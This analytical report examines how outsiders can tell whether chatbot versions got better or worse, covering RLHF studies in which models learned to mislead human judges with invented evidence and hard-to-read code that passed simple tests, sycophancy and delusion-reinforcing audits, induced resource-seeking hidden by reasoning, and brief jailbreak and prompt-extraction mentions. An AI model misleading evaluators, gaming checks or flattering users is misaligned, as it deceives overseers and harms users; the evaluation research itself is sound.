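A program can't check the answers to many of the questions people ask chatbots, such as whether a business plan is sound. For these, the nearest substitute is an expert with enough time to verify the details, and the time matters as much as the expertise. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and language models, and found that the judges rated answers with factual errors too favourably.

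Later outcomes for users are closer still to the gold reward. Examples are how well a student who revised with a chatbot does in an exam without it, and whether the chatbot's code still works after a month. These outcomes depend on much besides the chatbot, and they take so long to collect that the provider may have replaced the version by then. Continued use is a poor substitute, because people may well return to a chatbot that flatters them.

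Measuring approval and quality on the same prompts helps a researcher see where they conflict. Suppose 200 questions have known answers, and the old version gets 140 right and the new one 128. Voters who don't know the answers prefer the new version on 118 of the 200 questions. These totals show approval and quality moving in opposite directions, but the most informative questions are those that only the old version got right. If there are 30 of these and voters prefer the new version on 18, they are responding to something other than correctness, and the researcher can read those 18 answers to find out what.

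### An experiment on approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison on models before and after training, using two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. It was trained with one of two reward models, one learned from Chatbot Arena votes and the other from human judgments of similar arguments. In the second, a different model wrote programs for difficult problems and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

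They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers. Each person had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. Nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but approval rose. The table also gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only questions that both models got wrong.

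| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the reading model defended its wrong choices with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. The judges spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

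A later attempt to reproduce part of this work failed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the published code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward models had not seen the passages at all, so they could not recognise correct answers. Under these conditions, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment for the Arena-based reward with full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the shortened passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising proxy reward and falling accuracy did not return, which shows that the original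 result depended on more than the missing text.

The replication covers one of the three cases, and its researchers did not repeat the part with human judges. They accept that training on feedback can teach models to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how much ordinary RLHF does so. In the terms used here, a reward model that never sees the passage is a badly chosen reward, so Wen and colleagues' reading results are poor evidence of over-optimisation. They are still good evidence that quick human approval, even from careful judges, cannot serve as the measure of quality, because people who had the text and three minutes accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

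### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which it attributed to "an experimental chat version". This variant ranked second, or fifth with style control. Testers soon noticed that the Maverick they could download behaved differently, and the Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the variant's contests. According to The Decoder, the variant's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the operators called the variant "a customized model to optimize for human preference", said that Meta should have made this clearer, and changed their policies. They then added the released model to the site, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April.

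Unlike most successive releases, these two Mavericks belonged to the same family and reached the Arena within days of each other, so a new generation of base model or a change in voters' standards is unlikely to explain the gap. Tuning for conversation is by far the most likely explanation. The pair therefore shows that a developer can move a chatbot far up a vote-based ranking with little change to the underlying model, which a comparison of ordinary releases cannot show.

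Length and formatting seem to explain only part of the difference, because adjusting for them still left the variant fifth, far above 32nd. Tone may explain more, as the variant also did worse under sentiment control. But the difference in rank exaggerates the gap. The Decoder notes that score differences on the site were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above widely used Claude models.

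The case also lacks a measure of the variant's quality. The released Maverick did respectably on checked tests. Artificial Analysis gave it 50 on its index, against 53 for the leading DeepSeek model in the comparison, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models the organisation tracked at the time. But Meta did not release the variant, so outsiders could not run the same tests on it. The pair therefore shows that tuning can raise approval, but not whether it made the model more or less accurate.

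### How the measures fail

A measure can stop reflecting quality because developers train on it. The share of mathematics problems a model solves is a reasonable measure of quality if the model was trained on users' approval, but it is the proxy reward if the model was trained with RLVR on similar problems. In the second case, an outsider would need to look for damage elsewhere, such as in whether people can follow the solutions. Wen and colleagues' programming task took both the proxy reward and the measure of quality from one set of tests. The proxy reward used only the two simplest tests, while the measure of quality was passing every test in the set (34 per problem on average).

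Developers also optimise for the Arena itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that developers had unequal access to the site's data. Training on votes makes them a closer match for the proxy reward, so this is less of a problem when votes stand in for that reward. But choosing among many variants inflates the winner's score. If 27 variants were equally good and their measured scores differed only by independent chance errors, the highest-scoring one would on average score about two standard errors above its true level. A developer who publishes only that score can appear to have improved its model when it hasn't.

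Chiang and colleagues warn that fixed sets of test questions can leak into training data over time. A newer version is more likely to have seen them, so its score may hold steady or rise while its ability on unfamiliar questions falls. This would hide the decline the outsider is looking for. Critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied. Outsiders can rarely settle such a dispute from the scores. In their own tests, they can avoid the problem by writing new questions after both versions' training data ends, preferably about a text supplied in the prompt, so that the version with more recent knowledge has no advantage.

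Many researchers use a language model as the judge because it can grade thousands of answers cheaply. But the judge may have the same biases that the outsider is trying to detect. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) cites evidence that language-model judges often favour pleasing answers over factual substance. If a newer version's answers are longer and more flattering, a judge with these biases will score them as better, and the expected fall in quality will not appear in the scores. The DPO experiments described earlier also have this weakness, because they used GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward.

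An AI judge is safer to use when its task leaves less room for taste. The researcher can give it a verified answer and ask whether the chatbot's conclusion matches, rather than asking which answer is better. Where no verified answer exists, an expert can check a sample of the judge's decisions, drawn mainly from cases where it chose the longer or more agreeable answer, because a shared bias would do the most damage there.

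## Establishing that the behaviour changed

Even with good measures of approval and quality, an outsider cannot conclude that a chatbot changed just because two versions score differently. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a scoring program can reject a correct answer over a trivial difference in wording. The best-known comparison of chatbot versions had problems with its scoring and its choice of questions, and the dispute that followed helps show what a sound comparison needs.

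### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In mid-2023 OpenAI's API offered two snapshots each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one from March and one from June. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared both snapshots of each model on the same prompts. In the first version of the paper, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, respond to 100 sensitive questions that they were not supposed to answer directly, solve 50 easy programming problems from the website LeetCode, and complete 467 visual puzzles presented as grids of numbers.

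The result for prime numbers attracted the most attention. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step before answering. GPT-4's March snapshot followed it and averaged 821 characters per response, but the June snapshot averaged fewer than four, about the length of a bare "No".

A revised edition added composite numbers (whole numbers above 1 that are not prime) to this test, and GPT-4's score on the revised test fell from 84% to 51%. The edition also added several new tasks. In one, the models counted the "happy numbers" in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, as happens with 19 (82, 68, 100, 1). Others used opinion-poll questions, a medical licensing exam, and questions that the models answered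 by searching Wikipedia through a program built with the LangChain software.

| Task and measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|
| Happy numbers, correct counts | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
| The same, with a jailbreak prompt | 78% → 31% | 100% → 96% |
| Opinion questions answered (1,506) | 97.6% → 22.1% | up 2 points |
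| Programs accepted as written | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| Programs accepted after removing added text | 52% → 70% | 46% → 48% |
| Wikipedia questions, exact answers | 1.2% → 37.8% | down almost 9 points |
| Medical exam, correct answers | 86.6% → 82.4% | down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles solved | up 2 points | up 2 points |

Not all of the changes were declines. GPT-4 became better at refusing sensitive questions, even when the researchers added a jailbreak prompt with instructions to play an amoral, unfiltered chatbot. It also explained its refusals less, and its average reply to these questions shrank from over 600 characters to about 140. On the opinion poll, the June snapshot often replied that it had no personal opinions.

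Small changes in accuracy can hide larger changes in the answers. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so at most 8.2% went from right to wrong and at most 4.0% from wrong to right.

In the opinion poll, GPT-3.5 answered almost every question in both March and June, but 27% of its answers changed. To find out how much of this was chance, Chen and colleagues ran each snapshot twice. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot, so chance accounts for only a small part of the 27%.

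Chen and colleagues attribute much of GPT-4's decline to worse instruction following, which they tested separately. When the prompt asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the share of replies that complied fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. This figure exaggerates the change, because the June snapshot still put its answer in brackets and failed only because it capitalised the first letter.

A test of combined instructions is better evidence. GPT-4 followed three simple formatting instructions about equally well in both months, with changes of −2, +4 and −1 percentage points. Between the same months, its success rate fell by 24 points when the prompt combined removing quotation marks with adding a comma to each word, and by 9.2 points when it combined capitalising letters with adding commas. GPT-3.5 showed no consistent change in following instructions.

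### Capability and behaviour

Many readers took the first edition as proof that GPT-4 had become less able. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. Fine-tuning can suppress a capability without removing it. They also reported that Zaharia did not claim OpenAI had deliberately degraded the model.

The programming test illustrates the distinction. The prompt asked for code only, but the June snapshots added formatting marks around the code so that a chat window would display it properly. LeetCode's checker rejected these answers because the marks are not part of the program. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test penalised the newer model for formatting meant to make its answers more helpful, and never checked whether the code was correct. The revised edition removed the extra text before checking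 the code, and GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The programs had improved, although the score on the original measure fell by 42 points.

Format can also produce a false improvement. In the Wikipedia test, the LangChain program required each reply to be in a fixed format. In one example, GPT-4's March snapshot correctly identified two people as Democrats, but the program could not parse the reply and returned an error. Some of the rise from 1.2% to 37.8% may therefore come from better formatting rather than better research.

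The happy-number results support the same distinction. When the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. Asking for it raised the March score to 83.6% but the June score only to 35.2%. The June snapshot had lost most of the benefit of the instruction, while its direct answers were about as accurate as before. This suggests that it no longer responded to the instruction by working through the problem, though it doesn't prove that it was still able to do so.

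Whether a capability was lost or only suppressed may make little difference to users. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a change in behaviour can break a program built on the API just as a loss of capability can, and that people whose prompts stop working have to find new ones. The distinction matters more for inferring a cause, because a suppressed capability could have many explanations that a lost one could not, such as a new example format in fine-tuning.

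### Why the prime-number result depended on the questions

All 500 numbers in the first edition's test were prime, so a model could get every question right by always answering "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers. GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 did the reverse. In their view, all four snapshots were guessing, and fine-tuning had changed only which answer they favoured.

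Let p be the share of primes that a model calls prime, and q the share of composites that it wrongly calls prime. The first edition measured p alone. On a set with equal numbers of primes and composites, the score is

(p + 1 − q) / 2

A model that always answers "prime" (p = q = 1) has a balanced score of 50%, as does one that always answers "composite" (p = q = 0). Switching from the first answer to the second would lower the score on primes from 100% to 0% but leave the balanced score unchanged. The balanced score rises above 50% only if the model answers "prime" more often for primes than for composites.

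The revised edition used a balanced set and still found a fall from 84% to 51%, because its composites were much easier than those of Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30, so that a model could not spot them from the last digit or by a quick division. Chen and colleagues sampled composites uniformly. Of the 16,907 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, the range of both tests, only 906 have no factor below 30, so Narayanan and Kapoor excluded about 95% of the composites that Chen and colleagues could have drawn.

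If GPT-4's March snapshot again recognised 97.6% of the primes, a balanced score of 84% means it got about 70% of the composites right. It could have done this without a proper test for primes, because about 67% of composites in this range are even or end in 5. A model that called these composite and everything else prime would get almost exactly the same score.

| Way of answering | Primes only | Primes and uniformly sampled composites | Primes and composites without small factors |
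|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| "Composite" if even or ending in 5, otherwise "prime" | 100% | 84% | 50% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84% | about 50% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51% | about 50% |

The match shows that the two sides' results are compatible, but it does not prove that GPT-4 followed this rule. The March snapshot could tell many easy composites from primes but not the hard ones, and the June snapshot, which answered without any written reasoning, could not tell either kind from primes.

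GPT-4's written reasoning gives mixed evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor quote a March reply about 19,997 that listed every possible factor and said that none divided the number, without doing any division. An appendix to the revised edition includes a second reply to the same question, in which GPT-4 wrote out the result of each division. But the appendix also includes a reply about 4,323, where GPT-4 correctly calculated that dividing by 3 gives 1,441 and dividing by 11 gives 393, then wrongly said that both divisions left a remainder and concluded that the number was prime.

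The revised paper therefore establishes that GPT-4 became worse at this task with this prompt. It does not support the impression the first version gave, that GPT-4 went from being nearly perfect at mathematics to being almost unable to do it.

### Paired questions and a null test

The dispute was mostly about what the tests measured. A comparison also has to show that its result is larger than chance would produce, and what the smallest change it could have detected is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) sets out a method and tests it on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests.

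The comparison is paired, which means both versions answer the same questions and the researcher compares their answers to each one. Take the earlier example of 200 questions, of which the old version got 140 right and the new one 128. Suppose the old version alone got 30 right. Then both versions got 110 right, and the new version alone got 18 right. The other 152 questions, which both versions got right or both got wrong, give no evidence about which version is better.

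If the two versions were equally good, each of the 48 remaining questions would be as likely to favour one as the other. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √48, or about 6.9. The observed difference of 12 is only 1.7 standard deviations, short of the 2 or so that researchers usually require, so the apparent fall of 6 percentage points could be chance. Pairing still reduces the standard error of the difference, from about 4.7 points for two separate sets of questions to about 3.4.

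A null test shows how much of a difference to expect when nothing has changed. Each version answers all the questions twice, and the researcher compares the two sets of answers as if they came from different versions. The earlier test of GPT-3.5 on opinion questions was a simple example. In Kaplan's null tests on 40 configurations of his models, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

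Rewording a question many times does not provide much new evidence. For each of two topics, Kaplan wrote 30 questions with six wordings each, and treated the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, as independent observations. Answers to different wordings of a question tend to be correlated, and in his data this multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. A researcher who ignored this correlation would overstate the certainty of the comparison.

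A language model judged the answers. When it scored 600 of them again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Scoring errors made up only 2–16% of the variation in a comparison, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge. Kaplan also argues that a judge's biases cancel out when it scores both versions, but this is true only of biases that affect both equally. A preference for longer answers would not cancel out if one version writes longer answers.

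### Known doses and a stated bound

Before relying on a finding of no change, a researcher should know that the measurement can detect one. Kaplan created changes of known size by fine-tuning his models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He compared the results with a model fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions, because any fine-tuning can alter behaviour. After training on entirely harmful answers, Qwen was 12 percentage points less likely to turn down resources, access or autonomy that it did not need for its task.

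Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial chatbot in this way, but they can test their scoring. They might take the old version's answers, replace a tenth of them with answers the same version wrote when told to flatter the user, and check that the measured rate of flattery rises by the right amount. This would catch a scorer that misses obvious flattery, though it does not reproduce the effects of a change in training.

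The smallest change that a comparison is likely to detect is about 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to pass that threshold 80% of the time. In the example of 200 questions, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so the smallest detectable change is 2.8 × 3.4, or nearly 10 points. Reliably detecting a 6-point fall would take about 515 questions. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions.

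With his 30 questions, Kaplan could detect changes of about 3 points in a model that already gave the desired answer 95% of the time, because its answers varied little. For models with more variable answers, the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 11 points. Detecting changes in rare behaviours requires especially large samples. For example, distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

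When a comparison detects no change, the report should state how large a change could still exist. Kaplan uses the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers, with reasoning turned on, this range was ±3 points, so a large change under those conditions was very unlikely. For Llama trained on correct advice, the range was wider than ±5 points, and the null result meant only that he had not detected a change. He calculated these bounds after the experiments and did not fix in advance what would count as negligible, so the bounds are somewhat less convincing.

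An average over many behaviours can miss a real change. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, harmful training moved the overall score by only 2.6 points, well within chance variation, while the score for the resource-seeking questions fell by about 18. Kaplan picked that topic because the result was large, so he wrote new questions for the main experiments and found the smaller 12-point effect. An outsider who notices something odd in a chatbot should also confirm it with new prompts, because the prompts that raised the suspicion will tend to exaggerate the change.

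His procedure also calls for running both versions on the same server, because the same model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers. API users can't choose the server, but they can alternate requests between the two snapshots over the same days so that variation between servers affects both.

### How reasoning can hide a change

Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can turn this off. Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned models both ways. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's share of desired answers on the resource-seeking questions and that of a model trained on correct advice.

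| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning mode | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30 points lower. Measurements of the model's internal activity were consistent with the second result. At 75% harmful answers, the activity that Kaplan used as an indicator of power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%.

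A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. In a separate experiment on the 75% model, the fall was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with a 256-token limit, which usually cut the reasoning off before it finished. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots also seemed to hide part of the change, but that result was less certain.

Fewer than 2% of the model's replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so it was not reasoning towards bad answers and then writing good ones to cover them up. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed the model's direct answers, or that reasoning gives the original safety training more influence. He did not test either explanation directly.

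A comparison of reasoning models should therefore use the same reasoning setting for both versions, and ideally repeat the test with reasoning off. Otherwise, if a provider shortens its chatbot's default reasoning, the new version could reveal a tendency that training had created in an earlier one, and an outsider would attribute the change to the wrong release. The experiment used two small models and deliberately harmful training, so nobody knows how often this happens in commercial updates.

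### GPT-5 behind an alias

Audits of commercial chatbots have rarely met these standards. Kaplan mentions ChatLog, a 2023 project that tracked ChatGPT over time, and a 2026 study in which Naser traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan notes that none of the earlier studies of deployed models he reviews reports the smallest change it could have detected.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a change too large for this to matter much. The audit tested how chatbots respond to people drawn towards delusions or conspiracy theories. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations. Graders recorded harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy and reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3.

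The team ran its tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from mid-August, shortly after GPT-5 launched, on SpiralBench, the benchmark it had based its method on. On the 14 opening prompts used in both rounds, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, but far more helpful than harmful behaviour in October. GPT-5 itself graded both rounds. Human graders, who scored only the October conversations, also found more helpful than harmful behaviour, but the gap was smaller, with average scores per turn of 5.05 for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful.

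Both rounds used the model name gpt-5-chat-latest, which according to OpenAI's documentation "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". The name is an alias, so OpenAI was free to replace the model behind it. SpiralBench's creator is also an author of the later paper, but different teams ran the two rounds, and an unnoticed difference in their methods could have affected the results.

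GPT-4o's results stayed roughly level between the rounds, whereas a general change in the simulated user or the grading should have affected both models. GPT-4o also had plenty of room to move in the same direction as GPT-5, since the human graders gave it only 0.29 for helpful behaviour in October, against 12.70 for harmful. A fault that affected only GPT-5, such as a different setting in one of the rounds, remains possible. Neither round was repeated to measure chance variation, but chance is unlikely to explain a reversal this large. OpenAI probably changed the model behind the alias.

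In the tests, GPT-4o also showed much less harmful behaviour in the ChatGPT app, where it scored 7.40, than through the API. A change measured through an API alias may therefore be larger or smaller than the one app users experienced.

### Exact zeros from a dated snapshot

A change behind a dated snapshot would be more serious, because it would break the provider's promise to keep that snapshot fixed. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, claims to have found such a change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between May and June 2026.

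In this experiment, one model wrote answers using 11 strategies, such as working step by step or using analogies, and GPT-4o judged them against answers written with a fixed strategy. A program gave each strategy a weight that determined how often the model used it. The weight rose after a win and fell after a loss. Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another, and measured this by

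γ = ‖w_AB − w_B‖ / ‖w_B‖

Here w_B is the vector of weights learned on tasks of type B alone, w_AB is the vector learned on type B after training on type A, and the double bars denote a vector's length. If the earlier training makes no difference, γ is zero.

In May, eight runs gave values between 0.74 and 1.74, averaging 1.18. In June, eight more runs with the same procedure and model name all gave exactly 0. Liu reports that the difference is highly statistically significant and calls a silent update to GPT-4o the only plausible explanation.

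The exact zeros suggest instead a fault in the experiment. The strategies were drawn at random, so even a judge with no preferences would make some weights rise and others fall. In the paper's test, a judge that chose at random produced clearly unequal weights. Two lists from separate periods of learning should therefore almost never be identical, but they would be if the weights never changed, for example because requests to the judge failed and the program skipped the update. A new version of GPT-4o might have produced smaller values, but it is very unlikely to have produced eight exact zeros.

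Other results in the paper strengthen this suspicion. Liu reached GPT-4o through an intermediary called api2d. On 27 June, a repeat through another service, DMXAPI, again gave strong effects, with values of 0.99 and 1.17 for the two directions of transfer. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot earlier in June, it would have had to change it back within weeks. In a separate test, GPT-4o scored 0.0 for both preference and accuracy, which Liu excluded as a data artefact.

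A significance test cannot detect this kind of fault, because it only compares the numbers the program produced. Saving every raw reply and counting failed requests would probably have shown whether such a fault caused the June result. Sending a few prompts with predictable verdicts during each batch, such as asking the judge to choose between a good answer and a meaningless one, would probably have shown this too. Without these checks, the result is very weak evidence that OpenAI changed a dated snapshot.

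### What these comparisons say about cause

None of these studies measured whether people preferred the newer version, so none can show that approval rose while quality fell. Chen and colleagues come closest to a full comparison, but their results do not fit the pattern that over-optimisation predicts. GPT-4's programs were more often correct in June once the extra text was removed, and its answers to several kinds of question were much shorter. GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction. Training too hard on human preferences has more often made answers longer than shorter. A reward for brevity could have shortened GPT-4's answers, but so could new example answers or an effort to reduce costs.

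Chen, Zaharia and Zou think OpenAI probably added stronger safety measures to GPT-4, which would explain the refusals, and that the new marks around code were probably meant for display in a chat window. They also suggest that fine-tuning to improve one task can damage another. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a possible example, in which one snapshot may have been fine-tuned on more questions about primes and another on more questions about composites. Neither team had access to the training data, so these explanations are guesses.

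In the GPT-5 audit, responses through the alias became less flattering and showed more disagreement, the opposite of what heavier training on user approval should produce. Kirgis and colleagues link the broader improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 to decisions OpenAI made under public pressure. The timing fits, but the audit cannot show whether OpenAI changed the training or something around the model.

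Kaplan knew what caused the changes he measured because he had produced them himself, using supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward signal. Even training on correct medical advice reduced Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 percentage points and Qwen's, with reasoning off, by 31. A chatbot can therefore become much worse in ways that seem unrelated to its latest training, even if its developer optimised no reward.

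## Ruling out changes made outside the model's weights

A chatbot can also get worse without any new training, because of a change in its serving layer, such as a new system prompt or a hardware fault. Over-optimisation happens in training, so such a decline is not evidence of it.

### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the company's models.

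On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster. A message in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. After complaints, Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

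On 26 March, Anthropic released an update to make it faster and cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. The update was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug caused the deletion to repeat at every later turn. Claude therefore had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

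On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make Claude less wordy. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command) and 100 words for final answers, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests. On one test, this instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

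The table shows how these changes would have reached two users. The last column is based on the illustrative assumption that 60 of every 100 users keep the default effort, 40 regularly return to old sessions, and 24 do both.

| Dates (2026) | Keeps default effort, takes no long breaks | Chose high effort, takes long breaks | Users affected, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | less reasoning | no change | 60 |
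| 26 March–6 April | less reasoning | lost reasoning | 76 |
| 7–9 April | no change | lost reasoning | 40 |
| 10–15 April | no change | no change | 0 |
| 16–19 April | brevity instruction | brevity instruction | 100 |

At least one change was active on 41 of the 47 days. The two users would have disagreed about when Claude got worse and what was wrong with it. Anyone who read all the complaints together would have seen a decline that spread, eased and came back, even though no model's weights changed.

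Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not reproduce the problems at first. Many of its staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the caching bug harder to find. The bug also appeared only in resumed sessions, which Anthropic describes as a corner case, though some users worked mainly in them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), for example, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

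None of the changes affected the API. A user who had sent Opus 4.6 the same tasks through the API at high effort in both February and late March would probably have found no decline.

The brevity instruction also took effect on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Anyone who compared Opus 4.6 on 15 April with Opus 4.7 on 17 April in Claude Code would have been testing them under different system prompts. The default effort may have differed too, since by 23 April it was higher for Opus 4.7 than for other models. Such a comparison could even have missed a real change in the weights, because Opus 4.7 naturally writes more than Opus 4.6 and the instruction would have hidden some of that difference.

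### System prompts

A system prompt can change the tone and length of a chatbot's replies and how readily it disagrees. Companies also use system prompts to restrain habits that come from training. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, and in its programming tool Codex with an instruction not to mention goblins. An improvement in the app therefore does not show that the company retrained the model.

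Some companies publish their system prompts, and users have extracted others by persuading the chatbot to repeat them. A researcher who has both the old and the new prompt can send each to the same API snapshot with the same questions. Any difference beyond chance must come from the prompt.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tried to reproduce the behaviour of chatbot apps by adding the apps' system prompts to API requests. They compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the app and through the API on nine benchmarks, and had recovered system prompts for five of the versions. The prompts made the API's answers less consistent from run to run, as they are in the app, but the average absolute difference in accuracy between app and API barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points.

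One of the benchmarks measures sycophancy using posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each original post, in which forum members thought the writer was in the right, is paired with a rewritten version in which the writer is in the wrong. A chatbot that sides with the writer both times is agreeing with whoever asks. The table shows the percentage of 100 pairs in which each system avoided this, so higher scores mean less sycophancy.

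| System | API | API with recovered prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |

The recovered prompt brought the API's sycophancy score close to the app's only for GPT-5.4. For Claude Opus it moved the score away from the app's, and for Gemini it moved the score well past it. The recovered prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Even so, the prompt changed Gemini's score by 30 points, with the same model name and no retraining. A rise in flattery between two versions of an app is therefore weak evidence about training until researchers have ruled out a prompt change like this.

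### Reasoning effort

Lowering a model's reasoning effort usually produces faster answers with less visible reasoning, and the company may mention the change in release notes or a settings menu. Many APIs let developers set the effort, so a researcher can run the old snapshot at every level and check whether any reproduces the new behaviour. If one does, a change in effort could explain the behaviour without any retraining.

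The effect of reasoning effort on scores depends on the task. On WinoGrande, a test of which of two words fits a sentence, GPT-5.4 scored 94.0% through the API with reasoning and 85.4% without it. Moving between low, medium and high effort made less difference. Wang and colleagues compared these settings for four models on two benchmarks and found a statistically significant effect, of 2.2 points, in only one of the eight comparisons. These were short multiple-choice questions, and long programming sessions leave more room for extra reasoning to help.

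Reasoning effort and training can also jointly produce a fault. Kaplan's experiments showed that less reasoning can expose a tendency that training had already created, so a fault that appears after a cut in effort may still have been caused by training.

### Memory and earlier messages

Chatbot apps can add notes from a user's past chats to a new prompt and shorten a long conversation by deleting or summarising its older parts. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), on medical advice from chatbots, gives memories of earlier chats as one reason the same question may get different answers in the app and through the API.

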